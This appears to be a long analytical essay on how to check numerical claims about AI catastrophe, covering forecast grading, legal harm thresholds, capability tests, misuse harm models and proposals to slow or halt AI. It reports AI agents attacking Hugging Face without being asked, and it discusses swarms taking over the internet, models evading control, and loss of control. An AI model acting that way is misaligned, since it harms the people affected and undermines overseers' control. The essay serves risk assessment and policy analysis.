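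The weakest measure was the speed-up in AI research. After AI 2027 came out, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025. When a reader said the speed-up seemed crucial to the takeoff dates, the project replied that it wished it had better estimates.

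At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the graders moved this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, the AI 2027 side wrote that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than at grading, and that valuation had roughly caught up with it.

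### Why pace says little about the ending

AI 2027 itself shows why a good grade on pace can't support the ending. Both endings share the same events until late 2027, so they make identical predictions for 2025. For anyone comparing the two, the grades change the odds like this:

odds after = odds before × P(grades | everyone dies) / P(grades | humanity survives)

If the scenario gives no reason to expect different grades before the two endings, the two probabilities are equal and the fraction is 1. Someone who thought the deadly ending was twice as likely as the other before seeing the grades should still think so after seeing them.

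Pace could still matter indirectly. Carlsmith argues that faster AI improvement gives people less time to notice and correct failures, so a fast year might make loss of control somewhat more likely. But the forecaster would have to estimate how much more likely using an argument about how people respond, because a coding score doesn't measure that.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. There is even less to grade on safety. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade the claim "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

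### Asking for the deaths directly

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its questions in a way that avoids some of these problems. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. They gave separate probabilities for an AI catastrophe (at least 10% of people killed within a five-year period) and for extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive), both by 2100, so a forecaster who thought AI was "catastrophic" had to decide which of these totals they meant.

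Separate questions also show where people disagree. The experts thought an AI catastrophe six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but in both groups the median for extinction was a quarter or a fifth of the median for catastrophe. The groups therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about whether there would be an AI catastrophe, and to have had similar views on how often one would end in extinction. These ratios are rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't give anyone's conditional forecast. In the forecasts for Carlsmith's premises, by contrast, people disagreed mostly about what would happen after the first trillion dollars of damage. A trillion-dollar disaster might kill very few people, so a forecaster can consistently think that it probably wouldn't grow but that a disaster with 800 million deaths might.

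The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the groups together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it didn't. Later results count somewhat against the superforecasters on the pace of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers 38 questions that have since been settled, reports that both groups underestimated progress on three tests of language models. The experts gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on when powerful AI will arrive. It is much weaker evidence about how many people such an AI would kill, for the same reason that AI 2027's grades don't support its ending.

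The tournament's two questions still miss some outcomes. If AIs took control and killed nobody, both answers would be no. If they caused extinction over centuries, fewer than 10% of people might die of it in any five-year period, and most of the deaths would come after 2100, too late to count. Organisers could cover these cases by adding a question about permanent disempowerment and asking how many people would be dead five, 50 and 300 years after it began.

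## Checking harm thresholds and models of AI misuse

A harm threshold is a stated level of deaths or damage above which a law or a company's policy treats a risk as catastrophic. California law sets the threshold at more than 50 people. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted an AI event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 10% of humanity.

AI companies also have harm thresholds, and they test new models partly to find out whether criminals or terrorists could use them to do harm on that scale. These tests mostly measure what a model can do, so someone still has to estimate how much harm would follow, and few people have tried.

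### What counts as catastrophic

California enacted SB 53, its law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

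An earlier draft of California's bill set the harm threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act also started at 100. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists this among the important differences from California. New York then amended the act. The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's almost word for word, and the act adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as damage. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither state's definition includes a reason for setting the threshold at 50 rather than 100.

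The law firm's table shortens California's threshold to "50+ deaths", which leaves out serious injuries. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the legal definition but not the table's.

The companies' definitions vary much more. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* supplies the only company figures in this table:

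| Definition | People | Damage | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | A single incident |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| Anthropic, upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons (April 2026) | "Far beyond" Covid-19 | No figure | Not stated |
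| Google DeepMind, cyber and weapons thresholds (September 2025) | "Severe scale" | No figure | Harm added by AI |

An incident that killed 500 people and did $20 billion of damage would be at least ten times California's legal threshold for both deaths and damage, but would not meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI acknowledges that its threshold is high, and says its safeguards also address many smaller harms. About 7 million Covid-19 deaths have been officially reported, so if Anthropic means deaths, its upper threshold is at least 140,000 times California's. Anthropic's lower threshold for these weapons refers to "catastrophic damages" without giving a number. Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds in February 2026, though it still tests for them.

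SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require a calculation that connects a capability to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material".

### From a test result to an amount of harm

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. According to Anterola and colleagues, the card includes a test in which the model tries to break into a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" for cyber risk, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme.

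OpenAI's definition of "High" describes what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish. To get from two completions in ten to an amount of harm, a reviewer would need to know at least five more things:

1. How many people who want to attack a network can use the model despite the company's safeguards?
2. How many attacks does each of them attempt in a year?
3. How often do those attacks succeed against real organisations?
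4. How much damage does each successful attack do?
5. How much of that damage would they have done without the model?

The threshold requires no figure for any of these. The test comes closest to answering the third question, but Anterola and colleagues caution that it doesn't directly estimate how often real crimes would succeed.

Two successes in ten attempts is an imprecise measure even of capability. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, succeeded in six of ten attempts, for an interval of roughly 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview may be much better at this task or may partly have been lucky. Success also rises with the limit on how much text a model may process during an attempt, and the test's developers observed no plateau, so a score means little unless that limit is reported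 with it.

Capability tests are still useful because a company can run them before release and outsiders can repeat some of them, but someone has to connect the results to actual harm. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic came close to admitting that this connection was missing. Its upper weapons threshold depends on whether a model would "significantly help" capable groups. Anthropic wrote that many models already do if the phrase is read literally, that this reading doesn't match the risks its policy is about, and that it would probably revise the wording. "Significantly" is an unquantified assumption, and the company ended up arguing over its meaning after building the model.

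Anthropic estimates uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using an AI system, by running trials that compare laboratory plans written by people with and without a model's help. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the factor of two that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and Anterola and colleagues point out that the differences could be noise. A plan that scores twice as high also won't necessarily work twice as often, and nobody has measured how scores relate to success rates.

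### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to fill in the missing steps for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected harm from one kind of attack in a year as

*H* = *A* × *N* × *P* × *D*

Here *A* is the number of attackers, *N* the attempts each makes in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage from each success. They calculate *H* for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help and for one in which attackers use it, and take the difference as the harm that AI adds.

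Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. Suppose AI then raises the number of groups to 120, each group's attempts to 25, the success rate to 6% and the damage per success to $1.1 million. No input rises by more than 25%, but the expected harm almost doubles, to $198 million. A test of the model's skill might measure only the rise in the success rate from 5% to 6%.

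The SaferAI team modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to governments spying. They used a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics to divide each attack into the steps that had to succeed, then multiplied the steps' chances of success to get *P*. They used records of past incidents for the world without AI. An expert reviewed each model.

For the world with AI, they needed to know how each input changes with an AI's test score. No data exist on this, so they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. Each expert saw test problems of increasing difficulty and estimated what would happen to each input if an AI could solve them. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small businesses alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play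 five different experts, and one human expert looked through its answers for implausible ones.

The AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for fraudulent emails from amateurs. No single input explained the increases across the scenarios, so a company that measured only the chance of success would often miss much of the change.

Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, government spying and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' responses suggested that AI might get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues think part of the fall came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same, so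 the model could show a fall in harm that none of the simulated experts had predicted.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Three of the four inputs are quantities, and if all three were 70% lower, the total would be 0.3³, or under 3%, of the humans' total. The actual gap in added harm was more than tenfold in some cases. The humans may be the ones who are wrong, but eight of the nine results depend on a method that gave much lower answers in the only scenario where the team could compare it with people.

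Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their model assumes that attackers can get round every safeguard, so it overestimates the harm if safeguards work. It also assumes that defenders don't respond with AI of their own. It works poorly for attacks that don't happen today, because it scales up from a baseline, and theirs is zero. The nine scenarios don't cover all cybercrime, so adding up their harms wouldn't give a total. And the experts estimated averages without separately considering rare, enormous losses, which can make up much of the expected harm.

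Part of the work is already out of date. The team treated an AI that could solve every problem in its two test sets as a future possibility, but by July 2026 the best models were solving about 93% of one set.

### A total for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues calculated a total. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year if it were available to everyone. Of this, $49.65 billion would come from common crimes such as email fraud, and $18.25 billion from more skilled attackers.

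They acknowledge that little supports these inputs. They chose the figures for each type of crime to make the baseline add up to $500 billion, so common crime dominates the result because of their own choices. They also did not count any benefit from AI that helps defenders. If such AI prevented half of the added common crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and preventing all of it would leave $18.25 billion.

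Their comparison with the law is weaker than their total. They conclude that the harm from public access to such a model would be far above $1 billion, a benchmark they take from SB 53. But the law applies that figure to a single incident, while their total covers a year of harm worldwide. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. It is still a poor one, because $1 billion a year is 0.2% of the cybercrime they assume already happens, and almost any tool that helped criminals at all would exceed it. Their total could also be made up of 67,900 frauds of $1 million each, none of which would count as a catastrophe under the law.

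The calculation is more useful for showing how much a company's safeguards would have to achieve. Access restrictions would have to remove about 98.5% of the added harm to reduce it from $67.9 billion to $1 billion. If a company claims its access rules are strong enough, an auditor could ask for evidence of a reduction that large, or the company could propose a better benchmark and show that it meets it.

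They propose requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete the simulated break-in at all under fixed conditions, so their minimum threshold doesn't depend on the dollar total. To keep the decision from depending on one lucky attempt, they say the lower end of the confidence interval must be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky attempt would still trigger the threshold. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25%. The number of attempts also matters a great deal, because a model with a true success rate of 1% would have a 10% chance of triggering the threshold in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. If one success is too little evidence, the rule should require a lower end above some stated rate.

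### Why biological attacks have no comparable total

The same group applied the method to biological weapons and decided that it couldn't support a total. Researchers can use records of cybercrime to correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times. Experts can still estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the deaths per attack, though they have no record to check those estimates against.

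Anterola and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. They argue that AI currently helps most with the parts that depend on information. The parts that depend on materials and practical skill keep the overall chance of success low, so even large improvements in the other parts may matter little. They add that this protection is weakening as AI gets better at guiding and automating laboratory work.

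The arithmetic supports this argument less than it seems to. In a product, doubling any input doubles the result, however small the other inputs are. Suppose the stages that depend on information succeed 40% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, so 0.4% of attempts succeed. If AI raised the 40% to 80%, 0.8% of attempts would succeed and expected deaths would double. The increase is limited because no probability can exceed 100%. If the information stages already succeeded 80% of the time, better information could raise expected deaths by at most a quarter. A reviewer therefore needs the starting probability of each stage, as well as a judgment about which stage is hardest.

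### The epidemic forecasts and their missing tail

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. The institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, asked them to estimate directly the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026.

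The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025.

When AI passes a test five years early, either AI is more dangerous than the experts thought or the test is a weaker sign of danger than they thought. The experts made their forecasts before they knew AI would pass early and might answer differently now, so we can't conclude that the risk has become 1.5%.

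The forecasts also give a probability without a number of deaths. The smallest possible total comes from assuming that every such epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people:

0.003 × 100,000 = 300 expected deaths a year

0.015 × 100,000 = 1,500 expected deaths a year

On this calculation, AI adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. But "more than 100,000" has no upper limit, and some epidemics would kill far more. If one in a hundred of them killed 100 million people, those alone would add

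0.015 × 0.01 × 100 million = 15,000 expected deaths a year

This is ten times the original total, from events with a yearly chance of 0.015%. The next table shows how much depends on the share of epidemics that are this deadly, if all the others kill 100,000:

| Epidemics that kill 100 million | Expected deaths a year at 0.3% | Expected deaths a year at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1,500 |
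| 1 in 1,000 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,300 | 16,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 30,300 | 151,000 |

The right column has five times as many deaths as the left, and this is the change the experts estimated. The bottom row has about 100 times as many as the top, but the summary has no figure for that change. The experts may have had views on how deadly the worst epidemics would be, but the institute's question didn't cover this.

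The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes an epidemic "that causes 100,000 deaths", leaving out "more than". Anyone working from the abstract would therefore take 300 and 1,500 as best estimates, when they are lower bounds.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that certain AI capabilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, 14 times the minimum in the forecasting study. With that average, the forecasters' increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean about 17,000 extra deaths a year, compared with 1,200 using the minimum.

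The centre's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead gives an increase in probability from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies 1.7 to 2 million deaths per epidemic, depending on whether the 10,000 is the whole toll or only the increase. The two versions of the report differ on both the probability of an epidemic and its deadliness, so anyone quoting it should say which version they used.

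Leaving out the deadliest epidemics also lowers the estimated benefit of safeguards. The forecasters put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought it would fall to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their safeguards and the law required companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. If every epidemic caused only the minimum toll, these measures would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. If one epidemic in a hundred killed 100 million people instead, they would prevent about 9,300. A government could reject the measures as too expensive based on the first figure but adopt them based on the second, even though the forecast risk is the same.

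All these totals risk false precision. The institute could reduce that risk by asking forecasters for the chance of more than a million, ten million and 100 million deaths, as well as more than 100,000. It could also ask about smaller events, since the current question starts at 100,000 deaths, 2,000 times California's threshold of 50.

### What outsiders can check

California's law gives outsiders more information about large developers, which have to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they also have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. OpenAI responded to such laws in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

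None of this is an audit of overall impact. The earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but AGORA's copy of the final law only requires companies to describe how they use third parties. The law also prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a rule that is easier to apply to a number than to a verbal description. New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones if a large developer makes such a statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Neither law sets a maximum level of expected harm.

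Outsiders can check a model's capabilities best. Britain's AI Security Institute itself ran the simulated break-in on Mythos Preview, and reported that the model completed it in three of ten attempts at first and six of ten later. Anterola and colleagues note that no independent group has yet repeated the institute's work. Outsiders can check much less about who gets to use a model, because companies hold most of the information on how often their identity checks let the wrong people in, how often users get round the model's refusals, and how well the model is protected from theft. Anterola and colleagues think the European code or a successor to SB 53 could eventually support a shared minimum standard, but no existing body has the power to demand the information for such a standard.

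Regulators will see somewhat more than the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from using models inside the company, by default every three months, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers can also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

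## Checking plans to prevent an AI catastrophe

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have no official target to aim for, but their plans still depend on a claim about how much risk they would remove. A reviewer can ask for it in three parts:

risk removed = *r* × *a* × *f*

A plan's expected reduction in the chance of a catastrophe is *r* × *a* × *f*, where *r* is the chance of a catastrophe without the plan, *a* is the chance that people carry the plan out, and *f* is the share of the risk it removes if they do. Suppose *r* is 10%. A modest plan that has a 50% chance of adoption and would remove 40% of the risk gives an expected reduction of two percentage points. A drastic plan that would remove 90% of the risk but has a 2% chance of adoption gives a reduction of 0.18 points. Supporters of each kind of plan tend to talk about the factor that favors it, which is *f* for drastic plans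 and *a* for modest ones.

### Amodei's extra year or two

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei thought in January 2026 that slowing AI down was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. By September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

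He proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

His best argument is that researchers would learn more from extra time now than in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, but current models show the problems that researchers need to study. His plan also keeps the benefits of AI coming, and a company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic did.

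The claim about total consequences is in one sentence. Amodei writes that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and developers used it to advance alignment (getting AI to act as intended), "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". In November he added, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the right choices can make the risks "very small". A search for load-bearing assumptions, as in Assumption-Based Planning, finds at least four:

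| Assumption | What Amodei offers |
|---|---|
| Slowing down buys enough time | "An extra year or two" |
| Developers use the time well | A list of uses |
| This work removes much of the risk | "Greatly reduce", "very small" |
| Rivals don't cancel out the delay | An estimate of the American lead |

He quantifies the time and the lead, but describes the reduction in risk only in words.

### What the time would be used for

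The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what the co-founder would use a slowdown for: more careful operations, better alignment, more testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic has started on some of this. It has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and begun moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

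These figures are proxy measures, like the council's count of sandbags. An outsider can't tell from them how many vulnerabilities remain, or how much harder it has become to steal a model.

It is also unclear what level of risk Amodei would start from. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that in August Anthropic rated the risk of its models going off the rails as "low", up from "very low". In September one of its researchers resigned because he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. If "greatly reduce" means halving the risk, that would prevent 400 million expected deaths among people now alive if the risk started at 10%, but 4 million if it started at 0.1%.

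In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei asserts that careful work can make AI safe but doesn't argue for it. thezvi asks for a much better safety case.

A simple model shows what such a case would need. Suppose researchers have *T* years before AI becomes dangerous, a slowdown adds *D* years, and a catastrophe happens unless they have solved alignment by then. The slowdown prevents a catastrophe only if the solution takes longer than *T* but no longer than *T* + *D*:

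risk removed = P(*T* < years needed ≤ *T* + *D*)

If researchers have three years and a plan gives them two more, the plan's value depends only on the chance that they need between three and five years. Someone who puts that chance at 30% should be enthusiastic about the plan. Someone who thinks the work will take decades might put it at 2% and would expect almost nothing from the extra time. Real risks would fall more gradually than in this model, but it still shows that this chance is the figure to ask Amodei for.

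His critics mostly think the work will take longer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. He doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He gives no probability there, so his "many years" needs the same check.

### How much delay the measures would cause

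Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly better model to improve future ones. In the meantime Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, modelled the delay from each:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
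|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Even the longer wait delays the later milestone by less than half of "an extra year". The project generously assumed that the wait started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. The estimated delays are medians from wide distributions.

The six-week training delay does far less, putting off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Counting the full six weeks would overstate the delay in dangerous capabilities roughly fifteenfold.

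Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses a simpler calculation. He supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations of models to reach some dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, and he finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. But six waits of 60 to 90 days would come to 12 to 18 months, which is within Amodei's range and several times what Lifland's model gives. The multiplication is valid only if all progress stops during each wait, and in practice researchers would keep working with older models.

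The AI Futures Project's figures also need checking, since titotal found serious faults in its earlier timeline model. But anyone who supports the waiting period and thinks it would gain a year has to explain why work during the wait would achieve so little.

### If others don't slow down

Suppose one group of developers slows down enough to delay dangerous AI by *D* months, while a rival that is *L* months behind continues at full speed. The rival then builds it *L* months after the leader would have, whatever the leader does, so the world gains

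time = min(*D*, *L*)

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months, and American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The world would gain a few months at most if only Anthropic slowed down, and 6 to 12 months if every American company did. Gaining two extra years would require China to slow down too or fall further behind.

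The formula is too pessimistic if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because slowing the leader would then slow those companies too. Amodei also wants to increase *L* by restricting exports of advanced chips and stopping rivals from training cheap imitations on American models' answers. He thinks widening the lead over the next three to five years could make it easier to negotiate limits. But he expects dangerous swarms in 6 to 12 months, so domestic rules would have to control the risk until limits are negotiated.

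Other governments show little interest. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

A government willing to limit AI development would still need a way to check that others were doing the same. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI is SALT, the arms control talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles but can't distinguish a data centre where an AI is training its successor from one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

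### An international halt

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a more drastic plan in their 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use it for an internationally coordinated halt. They compare this with a race led by the US government, continued light regulation, and states sabotaging each other's projects, and judge that all three carry an "unacceptable" risk of catastrophe.

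The best argument for a halt is that nobody has to guess how long alignment will take, because *D* in the model above can be as long as researchers need. A halt that covered every country would also leave no rival to catch up. Barnett and Scher expect such a halt to reduce the dangers of misuse and great-power war as well as loss of control.

"Unacceptable" is still a claim about size without a figure. The benefit of a halt also depends heavily on how long it lasts. If a halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting 20. Someone who thinks alignment needs 20 years should credit this halt with about a third of the benefit of a permanent one, and possibly less if companies resumed work with better chips than they had when the halt began.

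The limits would also become less effective as training methods improved. A draft treaty from the same institute, by Scher and others, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after five years a run at the limit would produce a model that once needed 243 times as much computing. The draft also restricts research for this reason, but inspectors would find new ideas much harder to detect than large data centres.

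Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which combines an objection about *a* with objections about *f* and the benefits a pause would give up. thezvi asks him to separate them by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, the dispute is about diplomacy; otherwise, he and the institute disagree about how dangerous AI is or how much its benefits are worth.

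Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Without an international agreement, an American ban, like a slowdown, would gain at most as much time as the length of the American lead.

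### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. A state that saw a rival trying would start with covert interference or cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb the data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and combine it with controls to keep AI away from terrorists.

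This plan doesn't require states to trust each other, sign a treaty or change what they want, because they already spy on each other and have their own reasons to stop a rival from becoming unbeatable. The largest data centres are also hard to hide and easy to damage.

To prevent a dangerous project, though, the rival state has to detect it in time, be able to stop it and be willing to risk war. The state running the project has to believe all this and know which actions would provoke an attack. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold 41% of the time. Detection may be the least likely, because a state might have only months, or less, to notice that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself quickly, whereas a nuclear attack is obvious to everyone.

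A plan's total effect also includes the risks it adds. Suppose deterrence removed four percentage points of AI risk but added one point of risk of a catastrophic war, because states misread each other's projects or retaliated for sabotage. It would then reduce the total risk by only three points, just as the river town's wall saved fewer homes once someone counted the village downstream. Deterrence also does little about a project that no rival finds threatening. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an ordinary test rather than a bid for dominance.

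### Grading the companies' plans

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies on how they manage risk. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and a survey of the companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas. A panel of outside experts then gave grades from A to F. The existential safety grade covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, as well as its monitoring and safety research.

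Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grades, both C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies got a D or D−. No company got more than a D on existential safety, for the second edition in a row.

The reviewers' main reason was that companies expect to build superhuman AI soon but haven't published a credible plan for keeping control of it. In the previous edition, one reviewer wrote that none of the companies had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, wanted proof that companies could get the annual risk of losing control down to one in 100 million, comparable to the standard for nuclear reactors.

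Google DeepMind objected that the earlier edition of the index didn't capture all of the company's safety work. The complaint is reasonable for any index that relies on published material, since a company could raise its grade by describing what it already does. The institute also isn't neutral, because it campaigns against the technology these companies are trying to build. The outside panel helps, but the institute still chose the reviewers and the indicators.

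The index is also a poor substitute for an estimate of total consequences, because nobody has shown how much less likely a catastrophe is at a company with a C than at one with a D. The grades do show whether a company has published a plan that specialists find credible, and a reviewer needs such a plan to calculate its consequences.

### What a cut in risk is worth

Suppose a planner did estimate that the plan would cut this century's risk of extinction by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. David Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, showed in his 2022 paper *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* that the value of this cut depends greatly on the risk in later centuries.

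In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v* / *r*

With a risk of 20%, this is five centuries' worth. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting it by *f* × *r*, so the gain is

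*f* × *r* × *v* / *r* = *f* × *v*

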